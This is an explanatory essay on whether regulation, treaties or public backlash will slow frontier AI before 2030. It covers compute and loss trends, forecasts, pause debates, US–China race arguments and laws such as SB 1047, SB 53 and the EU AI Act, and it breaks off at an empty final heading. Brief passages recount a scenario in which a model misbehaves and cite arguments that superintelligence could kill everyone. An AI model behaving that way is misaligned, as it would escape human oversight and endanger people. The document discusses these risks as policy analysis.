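# Will regulation or public backlash slow frontier AI before 2030?

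## What would count as slowing, and what forecasters expect

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A few companies, called frontier labs, train them, and the best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Governments have begun to regulate these models, part of the public opposes them, and senior scientists at the labs now propose limits of their own. People who follow the field disagree about whether any of this will leave AI less advanced at the end of 2029 than it would otherwise have been, partly because they disagree about politics and partly because they use "slow" to mean quite different things.

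Slowing here means that a law or public pressure makes frontier AI reach a given level of capability later than it otherwise would have. If the best models at the end of 2029 can do only what they would otherwise have been able to do by the end of June 2029, the lag is six months. AI can improve very quickly and still be slowed in this sense. A stall doesn't count as slowing if its cause is unrelated to law or public pressure, such as a chip shortage or a dead end in research.

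Six months is also the working threshold for a "meaningful" lag. Someone who expects the decisive events to fit into a few weeks would set it lower. For scale, a comparison in *Data Insights*, a series from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

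Under this definition, the lag can't exceed the time since the restraint took effect, unless a lab loses abilities it already had. To produce a six-month lag by the end of 2029, a total halt would have to begin by the middle of that year, and a rule that halves the pace would have to take effect by the end of 2028.

### Four places to slow it

Chipmakers and data-centre builders supply compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The lab then trains the model, first by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards what works. Next, the lab's staff use the model, increasingly for AI research, which is called internal deployment. Finally, the lab may release the model to the public.

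A government can act on the supply of compute, on training, on internal deployment or on release. Release is the one outsiders notice, but restricting it affects the frontier least. If a regulator holds back a finished model for six months, customers have to wait, but the lab's researchers go on using it and the next training run starts on schedule. By the time the public gets the model, the lab has already surpassed it. A long delay could still slow the frontier, since a model that nobody can buy earns no money for the next data centre, but investors may well cover the shortfall.

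Customers wouldn't notice a limit on how labs use their own models internally, but it could matter a great deal. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If AI systems come to do most of the research that produces their successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, a rule about what labs may do with unreleased models would directly affect the pace of progress.

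Labs can make up some of the time lost even to a delay in training. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic worries that under a cap on pretraining, labs would try to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

### The baseline

Compute has the clearest trend. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips, it grew at about sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further more recently, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in the sales figures. Anyone who had extrapolated from 2023 would now see a large shortfall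 and could blame it on any regulation introduced in the meantime.

Training is harder to chart. The best public series is of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen before. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's own figures for 13 models, measured on unseen code from the company's codebase. Perplexity is loss on another scale. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old one. A six-month lag in 2029 might therefore mean a much bigger gap in ability than the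 same lag in 2024.

That depends on whether the new rate lasts. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and scaled up to use computing power it already had. If so, 2026 is a year of catching up and the curve should flatten again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the sample of unseen text is small.

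Two indexes of what models can do show no such bend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note of 5 December, METR tentatively explains the discrepancy by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Until someone settles this, projecting the 2026 rate to the end of 2029 gives a very high baseline, and ordinary disappointing research results would look like a slowdown caused by regulation.

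Pachocki published the figures with pacing in mind, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities rise without stopping their development. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and a description of the proposal. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Kaplan's first reservation is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether.

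### From a cut in compute to months of lag

With a doubling time of nine months, a one-off cut in compute by a fraction *c*, after which growth resumes at the old rate, delays compute growth by 9 × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) months. A 20% cut therefore causes a delay of about 2.9 months, and a six-month delay requires a cut of about 37%.

A lower growth rate sets progress back further, because the loss compounds. Over three years, a nine-month doubling time gives four doublings, or 16-fold growth. A 12-month doubling time gives only three, or eightfold growth, which the faster rate would have reached nine months earlier.

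That figure is for quarterly sales, but labs also run chips they bought in earlier years. Suppose the total stock had been growing at the same rate as sales before the restriction. This is close to the truth, since Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year. After three years of sales doubling every 12 months, the stock would be 10.3 times as large instead of 16 times, a lag of about 5.7 months (ignoring chips that wear out). Lengthening the doubling time by a third for three years would therefore fall just short of the threshold.

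All of this is measured in compute, which is an imperfect stand-in for capability. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in chip sales had just dropped from its 2023 peak. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

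Better data and methods also let labs get more from each unit of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency doubled about every 13 months. These were tiny training runs, and results may differ at frontier labs. Still, a lab that could not add chips would continue to make progress. But finding better methods requires experiments that use compute, so a deep cut in compute would slow that progress too. Nobody knows how a month of compute translates into months of capability well enough to say whether the estimates above are too high or too low.

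Pretraining loss is no better as a single measure of progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models improved a great deal. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal loss, have capability scores of 127 and 149.

### What forecasters expect

The available forecasts are about events, such as a restriction, a treaty or a pause, and such events can happen without producing any lag.

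The most careful forecast is about restrictions on releasing AI systems. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the round held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP asked whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the "initial public release" of an AI system because of safety concerns. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of this by 2030 at 50%. The median expert put it at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. In June, a US export-control order cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the organisers did not count it because the models had already been released.

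Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and to EU AI Act enforcement powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether companies can release it. Whichever group is right, the result would settle little about whether AI development slows, because blocking the release of one system in Europe is enough for the question to resolve as yes.

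The same panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it comes before 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15 to 18% by then. Predictions that a disaster will turn public opinion before 2030 therefore depend on an event these forecasters thought possible but unlikely.

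A treaty between the US and China could apply at earlier stages, to training and the supply of compute. Since March 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has had a question on this, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which requires that the treaty "controls or monitors AI development". The forecast for 2030 was 19% in July 2025. By October it was 16%, according to the site's collection *Forecasting AI Futures*, where a similar question, about a treaty that the two countries have *signed*, was at 26%. A country can sign a treaty without becoming party to it, which may explain part of the gap. But each question had only about two dozen forecasters, so much of the gap could be noise. A treaty that only monitors AI development would also count as a yes, even though it would not slow development.

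The remaining questions are about training. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024) would resolve yes only if one of them announced, before 2026, a pause for safety reasons on all runs above a certain size. Forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance in November 2025, with only weeks left.

Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, has a looser version that runs to the end of 2026. According to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, the contract pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons. In June 2026 the price implied a 13% chance. On 10 October traders on Polymarket, a rival exchange, put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month at 40%, according to 24/7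 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). A safety pause at Anthropic in October would also have satisfied Kalshi's rules, so a price of 13% would hardly have made sense by then.

Such a pause may be small. Within weeks, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks on safety grounds while smaller research continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). The delay seems to count under Kalshi's "any," unless a lab cannot pause a run it has not begun, but it is less than a quarter of the six-month threshold. None of these questions covers internal deployment, where a limit might matter most.

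### Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has written two long scenarios of different kinds that people often cite in this debate. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave its writers' best guess at the time about what would happen. In it, a fictional American lab called OpenBrain automates most of its own research by mid-2027 and makes progress ten times as fast. Governments mostly speed up development because the US and China are in an arms race, which intensifies after China steals a model. A leak about a misbehaving model causes public anger, which helps give officials a role in deciding what the lab does next.

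From there the story has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises it, the US centralises compute, puts outside overseers into the lab OpenBrain and has it switch to designs whose reasoning humans can read. The state gains control over the technology, but superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, still arrives with little delay.

AI Futures Project published the second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one it finds plausible enough to aim for. The scenario still includes a forecast that superintelligence will come in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively. With that action, it comes in 2040. The delay would come from what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries scale up slowly under an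 international deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) identifies a joint regulatory regime with China as the linchpin.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo says the US should regulate at home first and places the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. Under the definition above, a decision that late would leave between a few months and two years for a lag to build up before 2030. Even if events followed the plan exactly, nearly all of the ten-year delay would come after 2029.

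Plan A also depends on public opinion. In its scenario, the 2028 presidential candidates are constantly asked about AI and try out increasingly dramatic answers. A reader who commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the scenario seems to assume American leaders will see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, while most politicians treat them as separate. The reader added that voters who are angry at AI companies might prefer a candidate who simply promises to take the companies over. Both points seem fair. The Metaculus forecasters gave a 16% chance to a treaty that would only have to monitor AI development, while Plan A requires one that holds development back for a decade.

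## Who expects restraint and who expects the race to continue

A plan like that only works if voters and leaders react to AI in time. Some people think they will, mostly without being pushed. Others think campaigners will have to force them to, and others think competition will undo whatever the campaigners achieve. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, worry that restraint will succeed.

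### Society will adapt

The optimists' best-known argument is about forecasting. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues roughly as follows:

1. When people see a disaster coming, they often work hard to prevent it and succeed. The Y2K computer bug is one of Schubert's examples.
2. Forecasters underrate this reaction. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and many forecasters confuse predicting a disaster with warning what will happen if nobody acts.
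3. Predictions of disaster therefore tend to be too pessimistic, possibly including those about AI.

Schubert calls the forecasters' error sleepwalk bias. Commenters under the post cited the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples. One noted that only a representative sample of past warnings could show which way forecasters usually err. Schubert has no such sample and claims only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens.

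Schubert later listed five conditions that make a society more likely to actually sleepwalk into disaster, and AI could meet all of them. The disaster may arrive too fast, be hard to see coming, or matter less to voters than more immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may prevent cooperation, or the problem may be technically harder than people thought.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. He argued that no event would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, replies that AI is improving noticeably over years, which gives people time to see models fail and study why. By late 2023, President Biden had issued an executive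 order on AI, Britain had held a safety summit, and leading scientists had publicly warned of extinction, although AI had done little harm. Barnett expected rules to tighten as models improved, and gave a 60–90% chance that the US would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office in 2025. That is evidence against steadily tightening regulation, though it hardly refutes a forecast for 2035. Labs could also run deception tests without losing much time. Society can adapt without affecting frontier development, since courts and insurers can be slow to adopt AI while labs train new models as fast as ever. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points out that most systems for predicting things like criminal risk still use decades-old statistical techniques.

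### Has restraint worked before?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people worried about AI dismissed slowing it down as hopeless, yet were willing to attempt the enormous technical task of making superintelligence safe. But societies often hold back valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries restrict the genetic modification of humans without any explicit agreement to do so. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume, and that even ignorant regulation is quite good at slowing things down.

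Grace's list includes nuclear energy and human cloning. The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land is a similar case.

| Technology | Reason to proceed | What triggered restraint | Time to a binding rule | Who could defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Electricity without imported oil | Lawsuits, local opposition and fears about waste, then the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | 19 years from the first full-scale US plant (1957) to California's moratorium on new plants (1976); no national ban | Other states and countries; France built dozens of reactors |
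| Human reproductive cloning | Children for some infertile couples, scientific fame | The announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997 | Under a year to California's temporary ban; no federal statute bans it | Any clinic in a place without a ban |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | Faster travel, national prestige | Public anger at sonic booms, including those in tests over Oklahoma City in 1964 | Nine years from those tests to the federal ban of 1973 | Airlines on routes outside US airspace, as with Concorde |

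Governments restricted cloning quickly, but hardly anyone stood to make money from it, and the team that made Dolly needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb. Frontier AI already has paying customers and the backing of some of the world's richest companies. The US ban on supersonic flight over land was in place for decades before Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. It was easy to enforce because the noise, the aircraft and the regulator were all in the same country, whereas an AI lab that couldn't train a model in the US might try to do so abroad, if it could get the chips.

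Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a slowdown in AI. It was valuable and strategically important, and the US slowed down without a national ban while other countries kept building. US utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of that decade. The cancellations began before Three Mile Island, partly because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive, so protests and regulation were only part of the cause. If AI follows this pattern, delays and rising costs in construction could slow it more than a law about models.

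The timing is less encouraging for Grace's side, because the end of 2029 is seven years after the release of ChatGPT, and binding rules took longer than that in both industrial cases. A country that keeps building AI might also gain systems that speed up its own research, which other countries would find harder to tolerate than the electricity a country gained by continuing to build reactors.

### Restraint must be won

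Joep Meindertsma founded the protest movement PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. Its members don't expect governments to act unprompted. They hope that protests and pressure on legislators will turn widespread but mild public concern into something politicians can't ignore. Governments would then negotiate a treaty to stop training the most powerful general models until developers can show that such models are safe.

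Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, demand more and are less hopeful. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. If so, a lab that stops on its own achieves little. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 guess that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

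A halt would have to cover everyone. MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the US and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. They would also monitor large clusters of chips and restrict research into more efficient training. MIRI's staff don't think governments are likely to agree to such a halt in time, but they campaign for it because they think the alternatives are worse.

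*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an essay responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also puts the chance of an indefinite pause low, at between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI isn't very hard to build and that civilisation survives the next few decades. A six-month lag by 2030 requires far less than an indefinite pause, so the chance of slowing could be higher than 10%.

The clearest disagreement over feasibility came in September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate about an AI pause. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire. She said any realistic pause would leave out some countries, and research would move there. Safety researchers would lose access to the new models they need for their experiments. Chips and ideas would accumulate during the pause, so capabilities would jump once it ended. She argued that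 a pause strict enough to prevent all this would need intrusive policing worldwide.

Holly Elmore, an organiser of PauseAI protests in the US, argued in the same debate for taking the case to the public. Elmore thinks ordinary people are already receptive to a pause and don't need to master the technical arguments to support one. Asking openly for a pause also widens the range of measures that politicians will consider, so campaigners may get stricter rules even if they don't get a pause.

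This is a good answer to the claim that campaigning is pointless, but it doesn't address Belrose's point about a jump after a pause. If labs paused in 2027 and made up the lost ground by the end of 2029, AI would be as advanced by then as it would have been without the pause. MIRI's draft addresses this problem by restricting chips and research as well as training, but governments would have to agree to much more.

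### The race will continue

The race argument holds that restraint by one company or country mainly hands the lead to a rival that doesn't restrain itself. Between companies, it goes like this:

1. Several labs are close enough that if one stops, another will reach the same capability within months.
2. The lab that stops loses customers, researchers and investors to the others.
3. The others won't stop just because it did.

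So a lab has little reason to stop alone, and if it did, the frontier would hardly slow. A law that binds every lab would solve this problem, which makes the company race an argument for regulation if anything. The argument between countries is meant to rule out the law as well:

1. A national law leaves foreign labs free to continue.
2. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs will catch up or overtake them.
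3. American leaders will consider that worse than the dangers of going on.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, documents how widely American politicians and companies argue that restraint would help the country's rivals. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Abiri finds a similar attitude in Beijing, where regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content.

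### How quickly could China catch up?

China is a long way behind in compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

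China's AI development is limited more by chips than by electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap. But Huawei can't make enough good chips. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, its chips will provide roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia's, and US export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

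American policy could change this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that US exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones despite the shortage of chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, attributes this to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented just outside China, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). In November 2026 the US government and American labs moved to block all three, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end of the lead.

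If American labs had a nine-month lead, a six-month setback would still leave them ahead, provided that Chinese labs didn't speed up. If their lead were three to six months, the same setback would leave them with little or no lead. Distillation reduces the risk of losing the lead, because Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. This effect would weaken as the US got better at blocking distillation.

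Abiri also argues against the race argument on the grounds that American leads don't last. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the US had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Those figures are old, and more recent evidence on chips counts against Abiri's claim. If rivals do catch up within months, deregulation gains the US little, as Abiri says, but a pause could lose the lead just as quickly. Abiri answers that a brief lead isn't worth the dangers of racing for it.

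Grace uses a simple two-player game to question whether AI development is a race at all. A player who builds powerful AI gives up one unit. If only one player builds it, that player takes ten units from the other. But if either player builds it, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units and neither wins anything.

Grace works through the case where *p* is 50%, but the game can be solved for any value. If the other player holds back, building yields 9 × (1 − *p*) − 11*p*, or 9 − 20*p*, which beats holding back only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. Below 45%, both players do best to build whatever the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each does best to copy the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

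The numbers are invented, and extinction is surely worse than losing a contest. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. Even modest estimates of the danger then turn the race into a problem of trust. That helps only if each government believes the danger is real and can check that the other has stopped. A leader who puts the risk at 1% will still race, and so will one who puts it at 50% but is sure the other side is building.

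### Regulation as the danger

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. He argues that nuclear power was held back by the precautionary principle, the idea that developers should prove a technology safe before using it, and calls that a catastrophic mistake. Grace agrees that caution slowed nuclear power and cites it as evidence that restraint is possible, without arguing that it was wise.

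In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it, and of driving a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, supports the complaint about regulation with estimates by the economist Will Rinehart that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion, and that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours.

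The 1,140 hours, about seven months' work for one employee, are a serious burden for a start-up but a minor one for a frontier lab. City Journal itself argues that compliance costs protect incumbents from new competitors, and the frontier labs are incumbents. Rules of this kind could well damage the wider industry while barely slowing the most advanced models. The article's other main claim, that AI progress is already tapering off, has not held up.

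Abiri doubts that regulation slows innovation much. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Accelerationists can reply that a company may cope with one clear rule but not with fifty different state laws. Google and OpenAI made the same complaint to the government in 2025, and Google asked for preemption, a federal rule that would override state laws on frontier models.

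Accelerationists and pause advocates both believe that law could slow AI considerably, but they disagree about whether it should. The answer depends on how dangerous AI is and how much good it would do, so no record of what governments have done so far can settle it.

### Two questions of fact

Evidence can help with two narrower disputes. One is whether governments will make the labs do anything about chips, training or internal deployment that they wouldn't have done anyway. Barnett expects rules to tighten as AI becomes more powerful, and Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) observes that public alarm about new technologies has tended to bring demands for government action. People who accept the race argument expect leaders to back away from any rule that would cause real delay.

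The other dispute is whether public anger affects anything the labs depend on, such as electricity, building sites or money. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 US states organising against data centres, and urges people worried about AI to work with them. It concedes that these groups are protesting against higher electricity bills and strain on local water supplies, not against AI in the abstract. A developer who deals with those complaints, or builds somewhere else, may therefore lose very little time.

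## Whether laws and government orders have slowed the labs

As of December 2026, no frontier lab in the US, the EU or China needed a government's permission to train a model. Many labs had to publish safety plans, and Chinese companies needed approval before offering a chatbot to the public. The harshest American order took two models offline for 18 days, but their developer had already finished training them.

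Three questions help compare these measures: what a lab must do before it trains, uses or releases a model, whether anyone can refuse permission, and whether anyone has documented a delay.

### What California gave up

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, came closer to regulating training than any state law passed since. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to assess whether the model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage before releasing it or using it for anything except training and testing. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would have barred both.

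The restriction on use would have covered internal deployment, including AI research. But the developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing any official's approval in advance. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would drive developers out of California and make open-weight models too risky to publish. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

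A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law that makes labs publish safety plans and report incidents but doesn't require them to get permission to train or release models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| Law | Status | What a lab must do | Who can refuse | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Before training: safety plan, security, shutdown ability. Before use or release: risk assessment, and no use or release if the risk is unreasonable | No regulator in advance; a court could have intervened if the attorney general sued | None, as it never took effect |
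| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Nobody | None known |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Nobody | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Nobody | Not yet in force |

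California's SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duties before training, its required shutdown ability and its ban on using or releasing a dangerous model. It also carries much smaller penalties. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or $100 million for a $1 billion training run. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. It does require large labs to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

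The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar clause, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the law took effect.

SB 1047 might not have slowed the labs much either, because they would have assessed their own models and already ran many of the tests. Any delay would have come from cautious lawyers or a lawsuit. Newsom has since become keener on oversight. Cappelletti (2026) reported in September, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Newsom had signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

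### Europe can withdraw a model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can contest that presumption. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. It doesn't have to wait for an answer.

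Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For models with systemic risk, they must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

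Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No American state has a similar power to block a model. There seems to be no public case of the Commission using this power so far. If it did, the developer would lose European customers but could still train models and use them for research elsewhere.

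Europe's known delays mostly came from data protection law. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in 2023. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU that July, almost four months after its American launch, because the Irish regulator had asked for more information about privacy. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal Llama models (which process images as well as text) from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. In all three cases, the developer had already built the product that Europeans were waiting for.

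### Washington changes its mind

President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share safety test results, but it didn't require them to get approval before starting a run.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order that followed made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text in the legal database CounselStack. A few days later the Chinese lab DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model alarmed American investors, which strengthened the race argument. In May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips and of the files that make up the most advanced models.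 According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation.

The administration and its allies also tried to preempt state AI laws. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to block them for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an order to limit state rules that his administration considered burdensome, Gizmodo reported. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and in June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft bill to preempt certain state laws temporarily.

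SB 53 nevertheless remained in force, and by November New York had opened registration for labs under the RAISE Act. Preempting these laws would spare the labs some paperwork and legal risk, but it would hardly speed up research, because the laws aren't slowing it.

### The June order on early access

In 2026 the administration became more worried about AI models that are good at hacking. Trump planned to sign an order about them on 21 May but changed his mind hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the concern was about American competitiveness.

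Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". A lab can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, but neither step is required.

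The order doesn't restrict training or internal deployment, and it explicitly creates no authority to require a licence for developing or releasing a model, though it could still affect release dates. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their schedules. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether labs do so, since Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the details of its vetting process.

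### Eighteen days offline

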